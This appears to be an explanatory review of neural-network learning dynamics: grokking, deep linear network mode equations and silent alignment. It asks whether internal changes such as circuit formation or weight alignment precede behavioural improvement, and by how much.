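# Theories of Learning Dynamics That Predict Internal Structure Before a Change in Behaviour

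## What does it mean for internal structure to change before behaviour does?

Learning dynamics is the study of how neural networks change during training. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training is a long series of small corrections to them. Performance averaged over everything a network learns tends to improve smoothly, but the network often shows no sign of a particular ability for most of training, then acquires it in a short stretch. Several theories describe what happens to the weights before the ability appears. According to some of these theories, an observer with access to the weights could predict the change before the network's answers began to improve.

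*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known example. The researchers trained a very small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, to add two numbers modulo 113, that is, to give the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. The network had only one layer. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions and tested it on the rest. It soon answered all the training questions correctly, but its accuracy on the test questions stayed low for thousands of passes through the training data, then rose to nearly 100% after about 10,000 passes. Researchers use the term "grokking" for good test performance that arrives long after a network has fitted its training set.

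Nanda and colleagues analysed the trained network and found that it adds by rotation. It turns each number into an angle on a circle, combines the angles using trigonometric identities, and reads the answer off the result. The weights that do this form a circuit, the part of a network that carries out one identifiable computation. The researchers traced the circuit back through training and found that it began forming at about pass 1,400 and was in place by about pass 9,400. Test performance jumped after that, while the network was losing the answers it had memorised.

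### What training does to the weights

Researchers usually measure a network's behaviour by its loss and its accuracy. The loss measures how wrong the network's outputs are, and training is designed to lower it. Accuracy is the share of questions the network gets right, and it is the coarser measure. In an example from Zhao (2026), *From Approximation to Emergence*, a network's probability for the correct answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test question, but its accuracy may still be zero if a wrong answer remains slightly more probable each time.

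The usual training method is gradient descent. The computer works out how steeply the loss changes with each weight (the gradient), moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Theorists prefer gradient flow, the limit as the steps shrink to zero, because it turns training into a differential equation that they can sometimes solve exactly.

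The smallest two-layer network shows why such an equation can produce a long wait. It has two weights, a and b, in sequence, so an input x produces the output abx, and the correct output is x. If the inputs have variance one, the loss is ½(1 − ab)². Under gradient flow, a grows at the rate b(1 − ab) and b grows at the rate a(1 − ab), so each weight's speed depends on the size of the other. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this mutual dependence the dynamical feedback principle and base their whole account of layered networks on it. At a = b = 0 neither weight moves, although the loss is ½ and its minimum is 0. This is a saddle point, a setting of the weights where the gradient is zero but some directions still lower the loss. Here, raising a and b together lowers the loss, while raising one and lowering the other increases it.

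A network that starts close to a saddle point stays near it for a while, and its loss curve shows a plateau, a stretch of training in which the loss hardly changes. The plateau lasts longer when the initialisation scale, the typical size of the weights at the start, is smaller, because the weights then change more slowly.

Real networks store their weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. Any matrix breaks down into independent channels, each of which picks out one pattern in the input and produces one pattern in the output, scaled by a strength. The strength is the channel's singular value, and the two patterns are its singular vectors. The data for a task break down the same way, and each pair of input and output patterns in the data, together with its strength, is called a mode.

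Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, also matters for grokking. It keeps a network changing after the training loss is close to zero and the gradient of that loss is small. The addition network of Nanda and colleagues did not grok without weight decay or another form of regularisation.

### The lead

To claim that something inside the network changed first, one needs two times and a rule for fixing each. Let t_internal be the training step at which a stated internal measure crosses a stated threshold, and t_behaviour the step at which a stated measure of behaviour crosses its own. The lead is

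t_behaviour − t_internal.

The lead is positive if the internal measure changes before the behaviour it was meant to predict, and negative if it changes afterwards.

*ILDR* (Golwala, 2026) gives unusually explicit definitions of both times. The behavioural time is the first check at which accuracy on unseen questions exceeds 95%. The internal measure is the ratio of the distance between groups of inputs with different answers to the spread within each group, calculated in the network's second-to-last layer. The internal time is when this ratio reaches 2.5 times its value at step 3,000. Over eight runs of multiplication modulo 97 that differed only in their random seed, the internal time came an average of 950 steps before the behavioural time, with a standard deviation of 250. Golwala also timed the change in the overall size of the weights, which came an average of 450 steps after the behavioural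 time in the same runs.

The length of a lead therefore depends on which two measures are compared, so a network has no single lead. In the addition network, circuit formation starts at pass 1,400 and ends at pass 9,400, and the jump comes at about pass 10,000. The lead is about 8,600 passes counted from the start of circuit formation and about 600 counted from the end, and both are fair descriptions of the run.

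The size of a lead can also be given either as a number of steps (an absolute lead) or as a fraction of the waiting time (a lead fraction). Golwala and others count the waiting time from the first step of training to t_behaviour. Golwala's lead of 950 steps is between 9% and 24% of the wait, depending on the run. In a single run on a harder task, composing rearrangements of five objects, the ratio crossed its threshold at step 5,400 and accuracy followed at step 20,200, a lead of 14,800 steps, or 73% of the wait.

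The lead in steps and the lead as a fraction of the time to generalisation can respond differently to the learning rate, since smaller updates make all of training take longer. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, tracked the commutator defect, which measures how far apart the weights end up when the updates from two batches of training examples are applied in one order rather than the other. The defect is large where the loss surface is strongly curved. At the slowest learning rate, its rise preceded generalisation by about 128,000 steps, against roughly 1,100 at a learning rate some thirty times higher. If a lower learning rate only slowed training down, most of that difference would still appear, but the lead would stay a constant fraction of the time to generalisation. Instead, the fraction rose from 24% at a fast learning rate, through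 43%, to 95% at the slowest.

A 95% lead means that the signal appeared around step 8,000 and the ability around step 136,000. Someone who saw the signal would know that the loss surface was changing but would have very little idea when to expect the ability.

### Direction, size and effect on the output

A network can change internally in at least three ways, which need not happen together. Its weights can turn towards the direction the task requires, they can grow or shrink, or the structure they form can begin to influence the network's output.

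The directions in which a network acts on its inputs can change before its loss does. Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, analysed networks whose output is the input multiplied by two weight matrices in turn, with inputs whitened so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance. When the weights start very small, the singular vectors of the network's overall map align with those of the data early, at a time that does not depend on the initialisation scale. The singular values and the loss are still at their initial values then, and start to change only after a delay that grows with the logarithm of one over the initialisation scale. Smaller starting weights therefore widen the gap. This theorem applies to a simplified network, but *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners* (2021) reported a similar effect in nonlinear networks. It also reported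 that inputs with very unequal variances can disrupt the effect, because alignment then continues while the loss is already falling.

Weights can grow a lot before the loss changes much, even in the network with two weights. If a and b both start at 0.01, the output is 0.0001 times the input, when it should equal the input. If both weights then grow tenfold, to 0.1, their product rises to 0.01, but the loss falls only 2%, from 0.4999 to about 0.490. Weights can also shrink while structure forms. In the addition network, the total size of the weights fell smoothly while the circuit was forming, then fell faster once test performance began to improve.

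The output may be the last thing to change. A probe is a small classifier trained to read information from a network's internal activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer. Billa (2026), in *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, fitted probes to transformers that were learning tasks such as sorting and multiplication. At some points in training, the probe could extract the correct answer from the last layer although the network could not yet produce it. Because a probe does some learning of its own, its success shows that the information is available, not that the network uses it. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) describes grokking similarly, with internal features that improve slowly throughout training and a final output layer that fits the training data before those features are ready.

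### Staged, hidden and predictive change

Discussions of sudden learning tend to run together three claims that need quite different evidence.

The weakest claim is that learning comes in stages. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes the standard picture for networks with small starting weights, known as saddle-to-saddle dynamics, in which training passes close to one saddle point after another and the loss curve alternates between long plateaus and sharp drops. *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) adds that gradient flow leaves the saddle only after an initial waiting period. A loss curve can establish that learning has stages but nothing further, because a plateau looks the same whether the weights are forming a circuit or drifting aimlessly.

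A smooth loss curve doesn't rule out distinct stages of learning, because many sudden drops at different times can add up to a gradual decline. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split the loss by individual example and by direction of movement in weight space, and found abrupt changes that the average had concealed. In a network learning to add three-digit numbers, the loss curves for individual examples distinguished the digit positions, and splitting the loss by direction as well also revealed the skill of carrying a digit.

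A stronger claim is that learning is hidden during a stage, meaning that some internal measure moves steadily while behaviour stays flat. Researchers call such a quantity a progress measure. Nanda and colleagues built one by deleting the rotation circuit's contribution from the network's output and measuring how much worse the network did on its training questions. Early on the deletion made little difference, since the network was relying on memory. From pass 1,400 the deletion worsened performance more and more, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. This is good evidence of hidden change, but only for that measure. *How to Tame Grokking* (2026) also studied modular addition and tracked the effective number of dimensions that the network's internal activations occupy. That number stayed high for most of training and collapsed only near the jump, so it would have given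 very little warning.

The strongest claim is that the hidden change predicts the next stage. To support it, an observer must be able to compute the measure during the run, without knowing how the run ends, and must have set the threshold beforehand. The measure must also not cross that threshold in runs where the ability never appears. Nanda and colleagues' measure fails the first condition because it requires the particular frequencies that the finished circuit uses, which come from dissecting the finished network. They say they have no way to predict when the jump will happen. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) find that nearly all demonstrations of early warning are retrospective. Golwala comes closer to a real prediction, having chosen the thresholds on one run and kept them fixed for all the others. But a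 lead exists only in runs where the ability eventually appears, so a list of leads contains no information about false alarms.

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, checked whether the commutator defect gives false alarms. Two of the six arithmetic operations in the study never generalised, yet in those runs the defect still grew to between 30 and 50 times its early value, well past Xu's threshold of a tenfold rise. In the runs that generalised it grew more than 500-fold, which separates the two groups cleanly once training is over, but early in training the curves overlapped. Xu points out that training and test accuracy don't distinguish the groups in advance either, because a network with perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy may be about to generalise or may never do so.

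An internal event can also precede a change in behaviour simply because it happens early in every run. In Billa's networks, the effective number of dimensions dropped sharply within roughly the first 1,000 steps on every task. Hard tasks such as multiplication took thousands of steps to learn, so the low point always came first. The networks learned easy tasks such as copying during the drop, so there was no lead to measure.

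### Four accounts of the wait

The theories that try to explain what goes on during the wait fall into four families.

- **Modes in sequence.** A network learns the independent input-output patterns in its data one after another, strongest first, and each stays negligible for a while before it rises quickly.
- **Early alignment.** The weights turn towards the task while they are still too small to affect the output, and only afterwards grow.
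- **Weak features.** Useful internal features grow slowly through most of training, with contributions to the output that are at first too small to change the loss or accuracy noticeably.
- **Competing circuits.** A generalising circuit forms beside a memorising one and displaces it, because weight decay favours whichever of them can produce the right answers with smaller weights.

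## Why do deep linear networks learn one pattern at a time, and do their weights run ahead of their output?

The idea that networks learn modes in sequence comes from the study of deep linear networks, which only multiply an input by two or more weight matrices in turn. The product of several matrices is a single matrix, so the extra layers add nothing to what the network can compute, but they do change how it learns. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, solved the training equations for a special set of starting weights. Their solution gives the time at which the network learns each mode, and it can be used to calculate how far the weights run ahead of the output.

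### How the equations separate

The network has two weight matrices. W₁ carries the input x to a layer of hidden units, W₂ carries the hidden units' values to the output, and the output is W₂W₁x. Training lowers the squared error. With whitened inputs, the data affect training only through Σ, the matrix of correlations between inputs and correct outputs, and gradient flow takes the form

τ dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀ(Σ − W₂W₁)

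τ dW₂/dt = (Σ − W₂W₁)W₁ᵀ

Here ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns, the time constant τ is one over the learning rate, and Σ − W₂W₁ is the part of the task the network has not yet learned.

Each pair of singular vectors of Σ, with its strength s, is a mode of the task. Saxe and colleagues rewrote the weights in terms of these modes, so that each mode has one set of weights from its input pattern to the hidden units and another from the hidden units to its output pattern. The two sets strengthen each other and pull each other towards a shared direction among the hidden units. Sets from different modes push each other apart, because any overlap makes the network respond to one mode's input pattern with another mode's output pattern.

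This competition makes the equations hard to solve, so Saxe and colleagues chose starting weights that avoid it. They gave each mode its own direction among the hidden units, at right angles to all the others, and placed both of the mode's sets of weights along it. The competition terms are then zero and stay zero. Two numbers are enough to describe each mode, its strength a into the hidden layer and its strength b out of it:

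τ da/dt = b(s − ab),  τ db/dt = a(s − ab)

These are the equations of the two-weight network described earlier, with a target of s instead of 1. The difference a² − b² never changes during training, so layers that start equal, or balanced, remain equal. Let u = ab be the strength of the mode in the network's output. The product rule gives τ du/dt = (a² + b²)(s − u), and since a² and b² both equal u when the layers are balanced,

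τ du/dt = 2u(s − u).

From a starting strength u₀, the solution is

u(t) = s / [1 + (s/u₀ − 1)e^(−2st/τ)].

This is an S-shaped curve. While u is small it grows exponentially at the rate 2s/τ, and it levels off as it approaches s. It reaches half its final strength at

t½ = (τ/2s) ln(s/u₀ − 1).

Doubling a mode's strength roughly halves the wait. The starting strength matters much less, because it enters through a logarithm.

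### Two modes

Suppose a task has one mode of strength 2 and another of strength 1, with τ = 1 and a starting strength of 10⁻⁶ for both. The solution gives these times:

| Output strength, as a share of its final value | Mode with s = 2 | Mode with s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.08 | 5.81 |
| 50% | 3.63 | 6.91 |
| 90% | 4.18 | 8.01 |

The loss starts at 2.5 and has fallen by less than 2% at t = 2.5. It then drops to about 0.5 as the network learns the strong mode, stays there briefly, and drops again towards zero. Both modes grow from the start, but the strong one's exponential growth is twice as fast, so the weak one has reached only 0.0014 when the strong one is half learned.

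A network with a single weight matrix learns both modes together, with no plateau. The strength w of each mode follows τ dw/dt = s − w, so if w starts at zero, it reaches half its final value at τ ln 2, which is 0.69 time units for both modes. Learning the modes one after another therefore depends on having two layers that multiply each other, as well as on the data.

Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with networks that started from small random weights, where the modes do compete. The task had 32 input patterns, each paired with 1,000 output features. The formula reasonably approximated the learning curves of both a linear network and a network whose hidden units applied tanh, an S-shaped function. Competition and tanh both delayed learning relative to the formula. The researchers expected the match with nonlinear networks to depend on the task.

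### How far the weights run ahead

With balanced layers, a and b both equal √u, and they end at √s. Each therefore reaches half its final value when the output is at only a quarter of its own. To climb from a quarter to a half, the output needs a further

(τ/2s) ln 3.

For the mode with s = 1, this lead is 0.55 time units, from t = 6.36 to t = 6.91, or about 8% of the time from the start of training to t = 6.91. For s = 2, it is 0.27 time units, again about 8%.

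The lead does not depend on the starting strength. Reducing the starting strength from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻¹² doubles the wait for the weaker mode, to 13.8 time units, but the lead stays at 0.55 because all the extra time passes before either threshold is reached. The lead is then only 4% of the wait. With a starting strength of 0.1, the lead would be half of the wait, but the wait would be only 1.1 time units and there would be no plateau.

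The lead also depends on the threshold. If both the weights and the output must reach a fraction f of their final values, the lead is (τ/2s) ln((1 + f)/f). For s = 1, that gives 1.2 time units at a threshold of 10% and 0.37 at 90%. Measuring behaviour by the loss changes the lead even more. When the weights reach half their final value, the mode's contribution to the loss has already fallen by 44%, and it falls to half its starting value only 0.11 time units later.

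Even this small lead should not count as extra warning, because the weight is just the square root of the output strength.

An observer would learn exactly as much from seeing the output at a quarter of its final strength as from seeing the weights at half of theirs.

Adding layers lengthens the lead but lengthens the wait much more. For L matrices with equal starting strengths, Saxe and colleagues derived τ du/dt = L u^(2−2/L)(s − u). With three matrices and s = 1, each layer reaches half its final value when the output is at an eighth, which gives a lead of about 1.0 time unit. But from the same starting output of 10⁻⁶, the wait is about 99 time units, so the lead is only 1% of the wait. Growth no longer has a constant exponential rate, as *Neural LoFi with Backward Coupling* (2026) also points out. The rate is tiny while the weights are small, which is why the wait is so long.

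Noise in training might offer a better signal. Most training methods estimate the gradient from a random batch of examples, so every step contains some error. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) calculated the size of this noise along each mode in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*. They found that it peaks before the network has fully learned the mode, and they propose using the peak to predict when learning will be complete. For two matrices and error-free labels, though, their formula puts the peak exactly where the output reaches half its final strength, so the peak gives no lead over the halfway point. For four matrices, the depth of one network they tested, the peak comes later, at 60%. In their simulations, the noise slowed learning but did not change the order in which the network learned the modes, even when the weights were not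 exactly balanced or aligned.

### A forecast from the data

We can predict the order and timing of the modes before training starts. The singular values come from the training data, and together with the starting strength and the learning rate, they let us calculate when the network will learn each mode. This forecast uses nothing that happens inside the network during training, so it is not an internal precursor.

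The arrival of one mode also does not predict the arrival of the next. In the example, the strong mode arrives at 3.63 and the weak one at 6.91, a gap of 3.28 time units, or nearly half the weak mode's arrival time. But the equation for the weak mode contains no term from the strong one, so the weak mode would still arrive at 6.91 if the strong one were missing from the data. If the weak mode were missing, the strong one would still arrive at 3.63, and an observer who took it as a sign of another mode to come would have a false alarm.

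During the plateau, the logarithm of u rises steadily at the rate 2s/τ, so two readings would be enough to estimate s and the arrival time. The readings would have to be precise, since the weak mode is still at 0.0004 when t = 3. The observer would also need to know which input and output patterns to examine, which come from the data in this setting. But u is a property of the network's output, so the early warning comes from measuring behaviour more finely than the loss does.

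The forecast also depends on the training method. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares gradient flow with spectral gradient descent, an idealised form of the Muon training method that gives equal weight to every direction in the gradient matrix. With spectral gradient descent, the network learns all modes at the same rate, regardless of their singular values.

### Broad categories before fine ones

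Children generally learn broad distinctions, such as animals and plants, before finer ones, such as birds and fish. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) uses the mode equation to explain why. In its simplest example, a network receives the name of one of four items (canary, salmon, oak or rose) and has to produce that item's properties. All four items share one property, the two animals share another, the two plants share a third, and each item has a property of its own.

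The modes of this dataset are categories. One covers what all the items have in common, and the others separate animals from plants, the canary from the salmon, and the oak from the rose. Their strengths are in the ratio √7 : √3 : 1 : 1, because broad distinctions involve more items and properties. According to the formula, the network learns to separate animals from plants in about three fifths of the time it needs for the finer distinctions.

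Saxe and colleagues extended the result to larger hierarchies, using a family tree in which each property passes down the branches with a small chance of changing at every step. The singular values fall from the top of the tree to the bottom, so the network learns broad categories first. The learning time grows exponentially with depth if every branch splits into the same number of smaller ones. In other datasets, the groups at a middle level can differ enough from one another to give that level the largest singular values, and the network then learns it first.

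The hidden layer represents these categories before they are prominent in the output, but only in the sense that the separation between two items along a mode is proportional to √u in the hidden layer and to u in the output. In the two-mode example, at t = 3.63, the weak mode is 3.8% as strong as the strong mode in the hidden layer and 0.14% as strong in the output. A fine category is therefore easier to detect in the hidden layer while it is still faint. This relation holds for networks that started from small weights, but can fail if the initial weights were large.

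The output can also get worse on one property while the network improves overall. When the network has learned to recognise animals but not to separate birds from fish, it partly predicts that a salmon can fly, because a canary can. This error grows, then disappears as the network learns the finer mode that separates the two groups. The total error never rises, so a behavioural measure based on that one property would show a temporary decline that the loss does not.

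More complex networks also tend to learn broad categories first. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) describes a transformer trained on an artificial grammar with three levels of word category. The network had learned the broadest categories by step 24,000, the middle level by step 69,000 and the finest by step 134,000. These times are based on how the network's internal word vectors were grouped, so they show the order of learning but not whether the internal structure formed before the behaviour changed. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) is more closely connected to the theory, because it links broad and fine word categories to the singular values of language data and reports that models learn the broad ones faster.

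The order of learning alone is weak evidence for the mechanism. Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, found that the language model GPT-2 separated classes of verbs before it learned the peculiarities of individual verbs. For two of the classes, the gap was about 50 training steps. *Exemplars in Disguise* (2026) argues in response that models which store only individual examples, with no abstract classes, can produce the same order.

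### What the assumptions leave out

The solution requires starting weights that are already aligned with the data. Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, explain that balance does not guarantee this. In a balanced network, the singular vectors of neighbouring layers match each other, but they need not match those of the data, and the modes evolve separately only when they match both. Small random weights are approximately balanced but not aligned with the data, so a real network has to turn its weights as well as grow them. Martin and colleagues found that much of this turning can happen while the loss is flat. The 8% lead does not include any warning that this turning might give.

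The weights' lead over the output disappears when one layer starts much larger than the other. Nam and colleagues explain that the larger layer then hardly changes and the smaller one does nearly all the learning. The output is then proportional to the smaller layer's weight, so that weight and the output reach half their final values at the same time.

When inputs are correlated, the modes generally stop learning independently, unless the inputs vary along the same directions as the task's modes. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Pesme and Flammarion, 2023) analyses a simpler network that multiplies each input by two weights in sequence, and allows almost any correlations between inputs. In one example, the correct coefficients for two inputs are −0.2 and 2. Training from very small weights takes the network first to 0.2 and 0, then to 0 and 1.6, and then to the correct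 pair. The first coefficient grows with the wrong sign and returns to zero before reaching its correct value. What the network has already learned now affects what it learns next, but Pesme and Flammarion could still calculate every jump in advance from the data.

The exact solution no longer applies when the units are nonlinear. A tanh network is nearly linear while its weights are small, so the formula may describe its early training well, but Saxe and colleagues did not expect it to stay accurate later. The forecast can still hold in some nonlinear networks. Nam and colleagues describe a task made up of many separate skills, each of which is to tell whether a particular set of binary digits contains an odd or even number of ones. Some skills appear much more often in the training data than others. A model based on the S-shaped curve, calibrated only on the first skill, closely matched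 the times at which a two-layer nonlinear network acquired the rest. That model has the finished skills built in from the start and adjusts only their strengths, so it can forecast when the network will acquire each skill but not what the network builds beforehand.

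## Can features point the right way before the loss falls?

Weights that align with the task while the loss is still flat could give a longer lead than the 8% calculated above. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan named this effect silent alignment in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*.

### Measuring direction without size

Atanasov and colleagues tracked the direction of a network's features with the neural tangent kernel. For any input, one can list how much the network's output would change if each weight increased slightly. The kernel K(x, x′) compares the lists for two inputs by multiplying matching entries and adding up the products. It gives the effect that a small training step on x′ has on the output for x. Under gradient flow on the squared error, with a learning rate of one, the output for any input x changes at the rate

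df(x)/dt = Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)(yᵢ − f(xᵢ)),

where the sum runs over the training examples xᵢ and yᵢ is the correct output for each.

For P training examples, K is a table of P × P numbers. If y is the list of correct outputs, the alignment between the kernel and the task is

A = yᵀKy / (‖K‖ ‖y‖²),

where ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Doubling every entry of K leaves A unchanged, so A depends on the kernel's structure and not on its size. It reaches its maximum of 1 when K is proportional to yyᵀ. With two classes labelled +1 and −1, a step that raises the output for one example then raises it equally for the rest of its class and lowers it equally for the other class. If a step on one example had no effect on the others, 1,000 examples would give A = 0.03.

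The structure of the kernel affects how fast a network learns. Shan and Bordelon (2021), in *A Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training*, trained a network to separate odd from even handwritten digits. They then calculated that the loss would have fallen more slowly if the kernel had kept its starting structure, even when scaled up to the size of the final kernel.

### Two timescales

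Take a two-layer linear network with one output, f(x) = aᵀWx, where W holds the first layer's weights and a the second's. The inputs are whitened, and the correct output is s(β·x), where β is a direction of unit length and s is the strength of the task. The weights start at random with typical size σ. Gradient flow gives

da/dt = W(sβ − Wᵀa),  dW/dt = a(sβ − Wᵀa)ᵀ.

Early in training, Wᵀa is a product of two small quantities, so we can drop it. Let w = Wβ, the part of the first layer that responds to the direction β. Then

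da/dt = sw,  dw/dt = sa.

The sum a + w grows as e^(st) and the difference a − w shrinks as e^(−st). The first-layer weights for directions at right angles to β do not change. The useful part of the first layer therefore outgrows the rest by a factor of order e^(st) and dominates after a time of order 1/s. The initialisation scale does not affect this time, because it multiplies both parts equally.

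The network's output along β is a·w, which grows as σ²e^(2st). It affects the loss appreciably only when it becomes comparable with s, which Atanasov and colleagues estimate happens at a time of order (1/s) log(s/σ²). Their full solution, the S-shaped curve of the mode equations, reaches its halfway point at about half that time, (1/2s) log(s/σ²). Each tenfold reduction in σ therefore lengthens the lead by about 2.3/s.

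For example, let s = 1 and σ = 0.001, in a network with large and equal numbers of inputs and hidden units. These equations give:

| Time | Angle between the network's overall map and β | Output strength (target 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 90° | almost 0 |
| 1 | 28° | 0.000004 |
| 2 | 11° | 0.00003 |
| 3 | 4° | 0.0002 |
| 7.25 | 0.1° | 0.5 |

At t = 3 the loss has fallen by only 0.04%. The output reaches half its final strength at t = 7.25, so the lead counted from t = 3 is 4.25 time units, or 59% of the time from the start to the halfway point. With σ reduced to one millionth, the first four angles stay the same, but the halfway point moves to t = 14.2 and the lead grows to 79% of that time.

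### Digits and photographs

Atanasov and colleagues looked for the effect in a two-layer network of ReLU units, which leave positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. They trained it on 1,000 whitened MNIST images of handwritten 0s and 1s. The alignment levelled off at about t = 50, while the loss and the overall size of the kernel began to move at about t = 300.

They also compared the trained network with kernel regression, a standard method that fits data using a fixed kernel. If the features settle before the network learns anything, regression with the final kernel should give the same answers as the network. On new digits, regression with the final kernel nearly matched the network, while regression with the starting kernel did not. This check would be uninformative for a linear network, which ends up matching regression with its final kernel even when its features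 turn late.

The researchers then trained a Wide-ResNet, an image-recognition network, with eight trainable layers on 100 whitened photographs from two classes. Alignment finished before the kernel started to grow appreciably. They used Adam, a training method that sets a separate step size for each weight, but calculated the kernel without those step sizes, so it was not exactly the kernel that governed the network's outputs. In a repeat run with unwhitened photographs, the loss fell substantially before alignment was complete.

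### When the early direction is not the final one

The unwhitened run behaved as the theory predicts. With correlated inputs, or inputs of unequal variance, the first layer initially turns towards the input covariance matrix times β, the direction in which inputs and correct outputs correlate most strongly. If two uncorrelated inputs have variances of 4 and 1 and should count equally, the early weights favour the first by four to one, which is 31° from the correct direction. The first layer then has to correct its direction while the loss is falling.

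Atanasov and colleagues varied this effect by partially whitening 1,000 photographs. The alignment of a two-layer ReLU network stabilised sooner when the inputs were closer to fully whitened. With the raw photographs, the loss fell on several timescales and the alignment kept changing as it fell.

In a linear network with L layers, where L is at least 3, the time for the loss to halve grows as σ^(−(L−2)) as the scale of the starting weights, σ, shrinks. This is because each weight's early growth depends on a product of at least two other small weights. The alignment time grows in the same way. In simulations of three-layer networks, the first layer still aligned before the loss halved. Smaller starting weights increase this lead in steps, but it remains roughly the same fraction of the time the loss takes to halve.

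Tasks with several modes need smaller starting weights, since the weakest mode has to align before the network learns the strongest. If the strongest mode is ten times as strong as the weakest, the logarithm in the second timescale must be well above 10, so the starting strength must be far below 1/22,000 of the strongest mode's strength. In a two-layer network trained on whitened images of all ten digits, alignment clearly preceded the fall in the loss. The order was less clear in deeper networks.

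### Many modes at once

In October 2026, Martin and colleagues derived both phases exactly for large two-layer linear networks that learn many modes. The overall map is UVᵀ, where V holds the first layer's weights and U the second's. U starts at zero. The columns of V start in random, mutually perpendicular directions, each with squared length 2ρ, so the initialisation scale ρ is a squared size, like σ² above. The numbers of inputs, hidden units and outputs all grow in proportion, with fewer hidden units than inputs. If there were at least as many hidden units as inputs, this starting point would fix the map's singular vectors from the outset, and no alignment would occur.

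At any fixed time t, the map shrinks to zero in proportion to ρ as ρ shrinks, so the loss stays at its initial value. But the map divided by ρ has a definite limit:

UVᵀ/ρ → 2 sinh(tΣ) RRᵀ cosh(t(ΣᵀΣ)^½).

Σ is again the matrix of correlations between inputs and correct outputs, R contains the random starting directions, and sinh and cosh act on the singular values. For large t, a mode of strength x grows by a factor of about e^(2xt). Strong modes therefore outgrow weak ones, and the singular vectors turn towards those of Σ at a rate that does not depend on ρ.

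That rate depends on the gaps between modes. Martin and colleagues proved that the squared error in the directions of the k strongest modes shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2gt), where g is the difference in strength between mode k and the next one. This bound falls a hundredfold in 2.3 time units when the gap is 1, and in 23 when it is 0.1. When the strengths form a continuous range with no gap, the guaranteed rate drops to 1/t. A network can therefore find the overall set of useful directions well before it separates two modes of similar strength.

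Learning takes place on the longer timescale t = c log(1/ρ) (Martin and colleagues write s for c). By time t, a mode of strength x has grown to about ρe^(2xt) = ρ^(1−2cx). As ρ shrinks, this goes to zero if x is below 1/(2c). If x is above 1/(2c), the mode has already reached its full strength. The threshold 1/(2c) moves down through the singular values as training continues. The network has learned the modes stronger than 2 at c = 0.25, those stronger than 1 at c = 0.5, and those stronger than 0.5 at c = 1. Learning stops when the network has learned every mode or has no hidden units left.

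The loss falls in steps when there are few modes, as in the two-mode example earlier, but with very many modes the steps merge into a smooth decline. In the limit of small ρ, all the remaining loss comes from modes below the threshold and none from misaligned singular vectors. Martin and colleagues therefore call the loss "a poor clock" for feature learning.

Their simulations had 500 inputs, 500 outputs, 375 hidden units and 275 modes to learn. As ρ shrank, the curves of alignment against t converged on a single curve, while the loss started to fall later and later. The loss curves converged when plotted against t/log(1/ρ) instead.

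The lead grows only logarithmically as the initial weights shrink, so making it much longer requires extremely small weights. The paper's most detailed picture of the moving threshold uses ρ = 10⁻⁴⁰, far below any normal starting scale, yet a mode of strength 1 still arrives after only about 46 time units.

Martin and colleagues assumed whitened inputs, but they point out that the input covariance drops out of the equations when the weights are very small, so early alignment should also occur with correlated inputs. This agrees with the earlier finding, since the weights turn towards the input-output correlations whether or not the inputs are whitened. Whitening ensures that this early direction is also the final one.

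### Networks with ReLU units

Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues (2026), in *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks*, proved a similar result for two-layer ReLU networks that learn a linear function from single random examples. If the starting weights are small enough, every hidden unit turns towards the target direction or its opposite while the network's output is still negligible. The sign of the unit's output weight determines which way it turns. The output weight and the component of the unit's input weights along the target drive each other's growth, as a and w do in the linear network. Tinaz, Xie and Soltanolkotabi (2026), in *When Both Layers Learn*, had already analysed the case of two hidden units, where the number of steps to alignment is inversely proportional to the learning rate times the strength of the target.

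In a run with 1,000 hidden units, Tsikouras and colleagues found that the largest angle between any unit and its target first fell below 0.05 radians (about 3°) at step 3,540 and stayed below it from step 4,340. The loss crossed 10⁻⁶ at step 6,440. That is 2,900 steps after the angle first crossed its threshold, or 45% of the run up to that point, and 2,100 steps (33%) after the angle settled below it. Both figures overstate the lead, because the loss had begun to fall well before step 6,440, when it was about 1/500,000 of its starting value. A threshold closer to the start of the drop would give a shorter lead.

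The lead also grows logarithmically in classification. Yeom, Ha and Lee (2026), in *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting*, studied two-layer ReLU networks that sort examples into two classes. Each hidden unit commits to one class, or stops responding to any training example, by a time that does not depend on the initialisation scale. The network's output stays small for a time proportional to the logarithm of one over that scale, so this phase lasts longer when the scale is smaller.

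But early alignment can hurt performance on new data. The units turn towards the average of the training examples in their class, which differs from the true centre of the class when examples are few. Very small starting weights make the units align more closely with that average, and Yeom and colleagues call the resulting error over-alignment. In experiments with larger image classifiers, they scaled down the network's output, which has an equivalent effect. Accuracy on new images improved at first and then declined. Shrinking the starting weights to get a longer warning may therefore produce a worse network.

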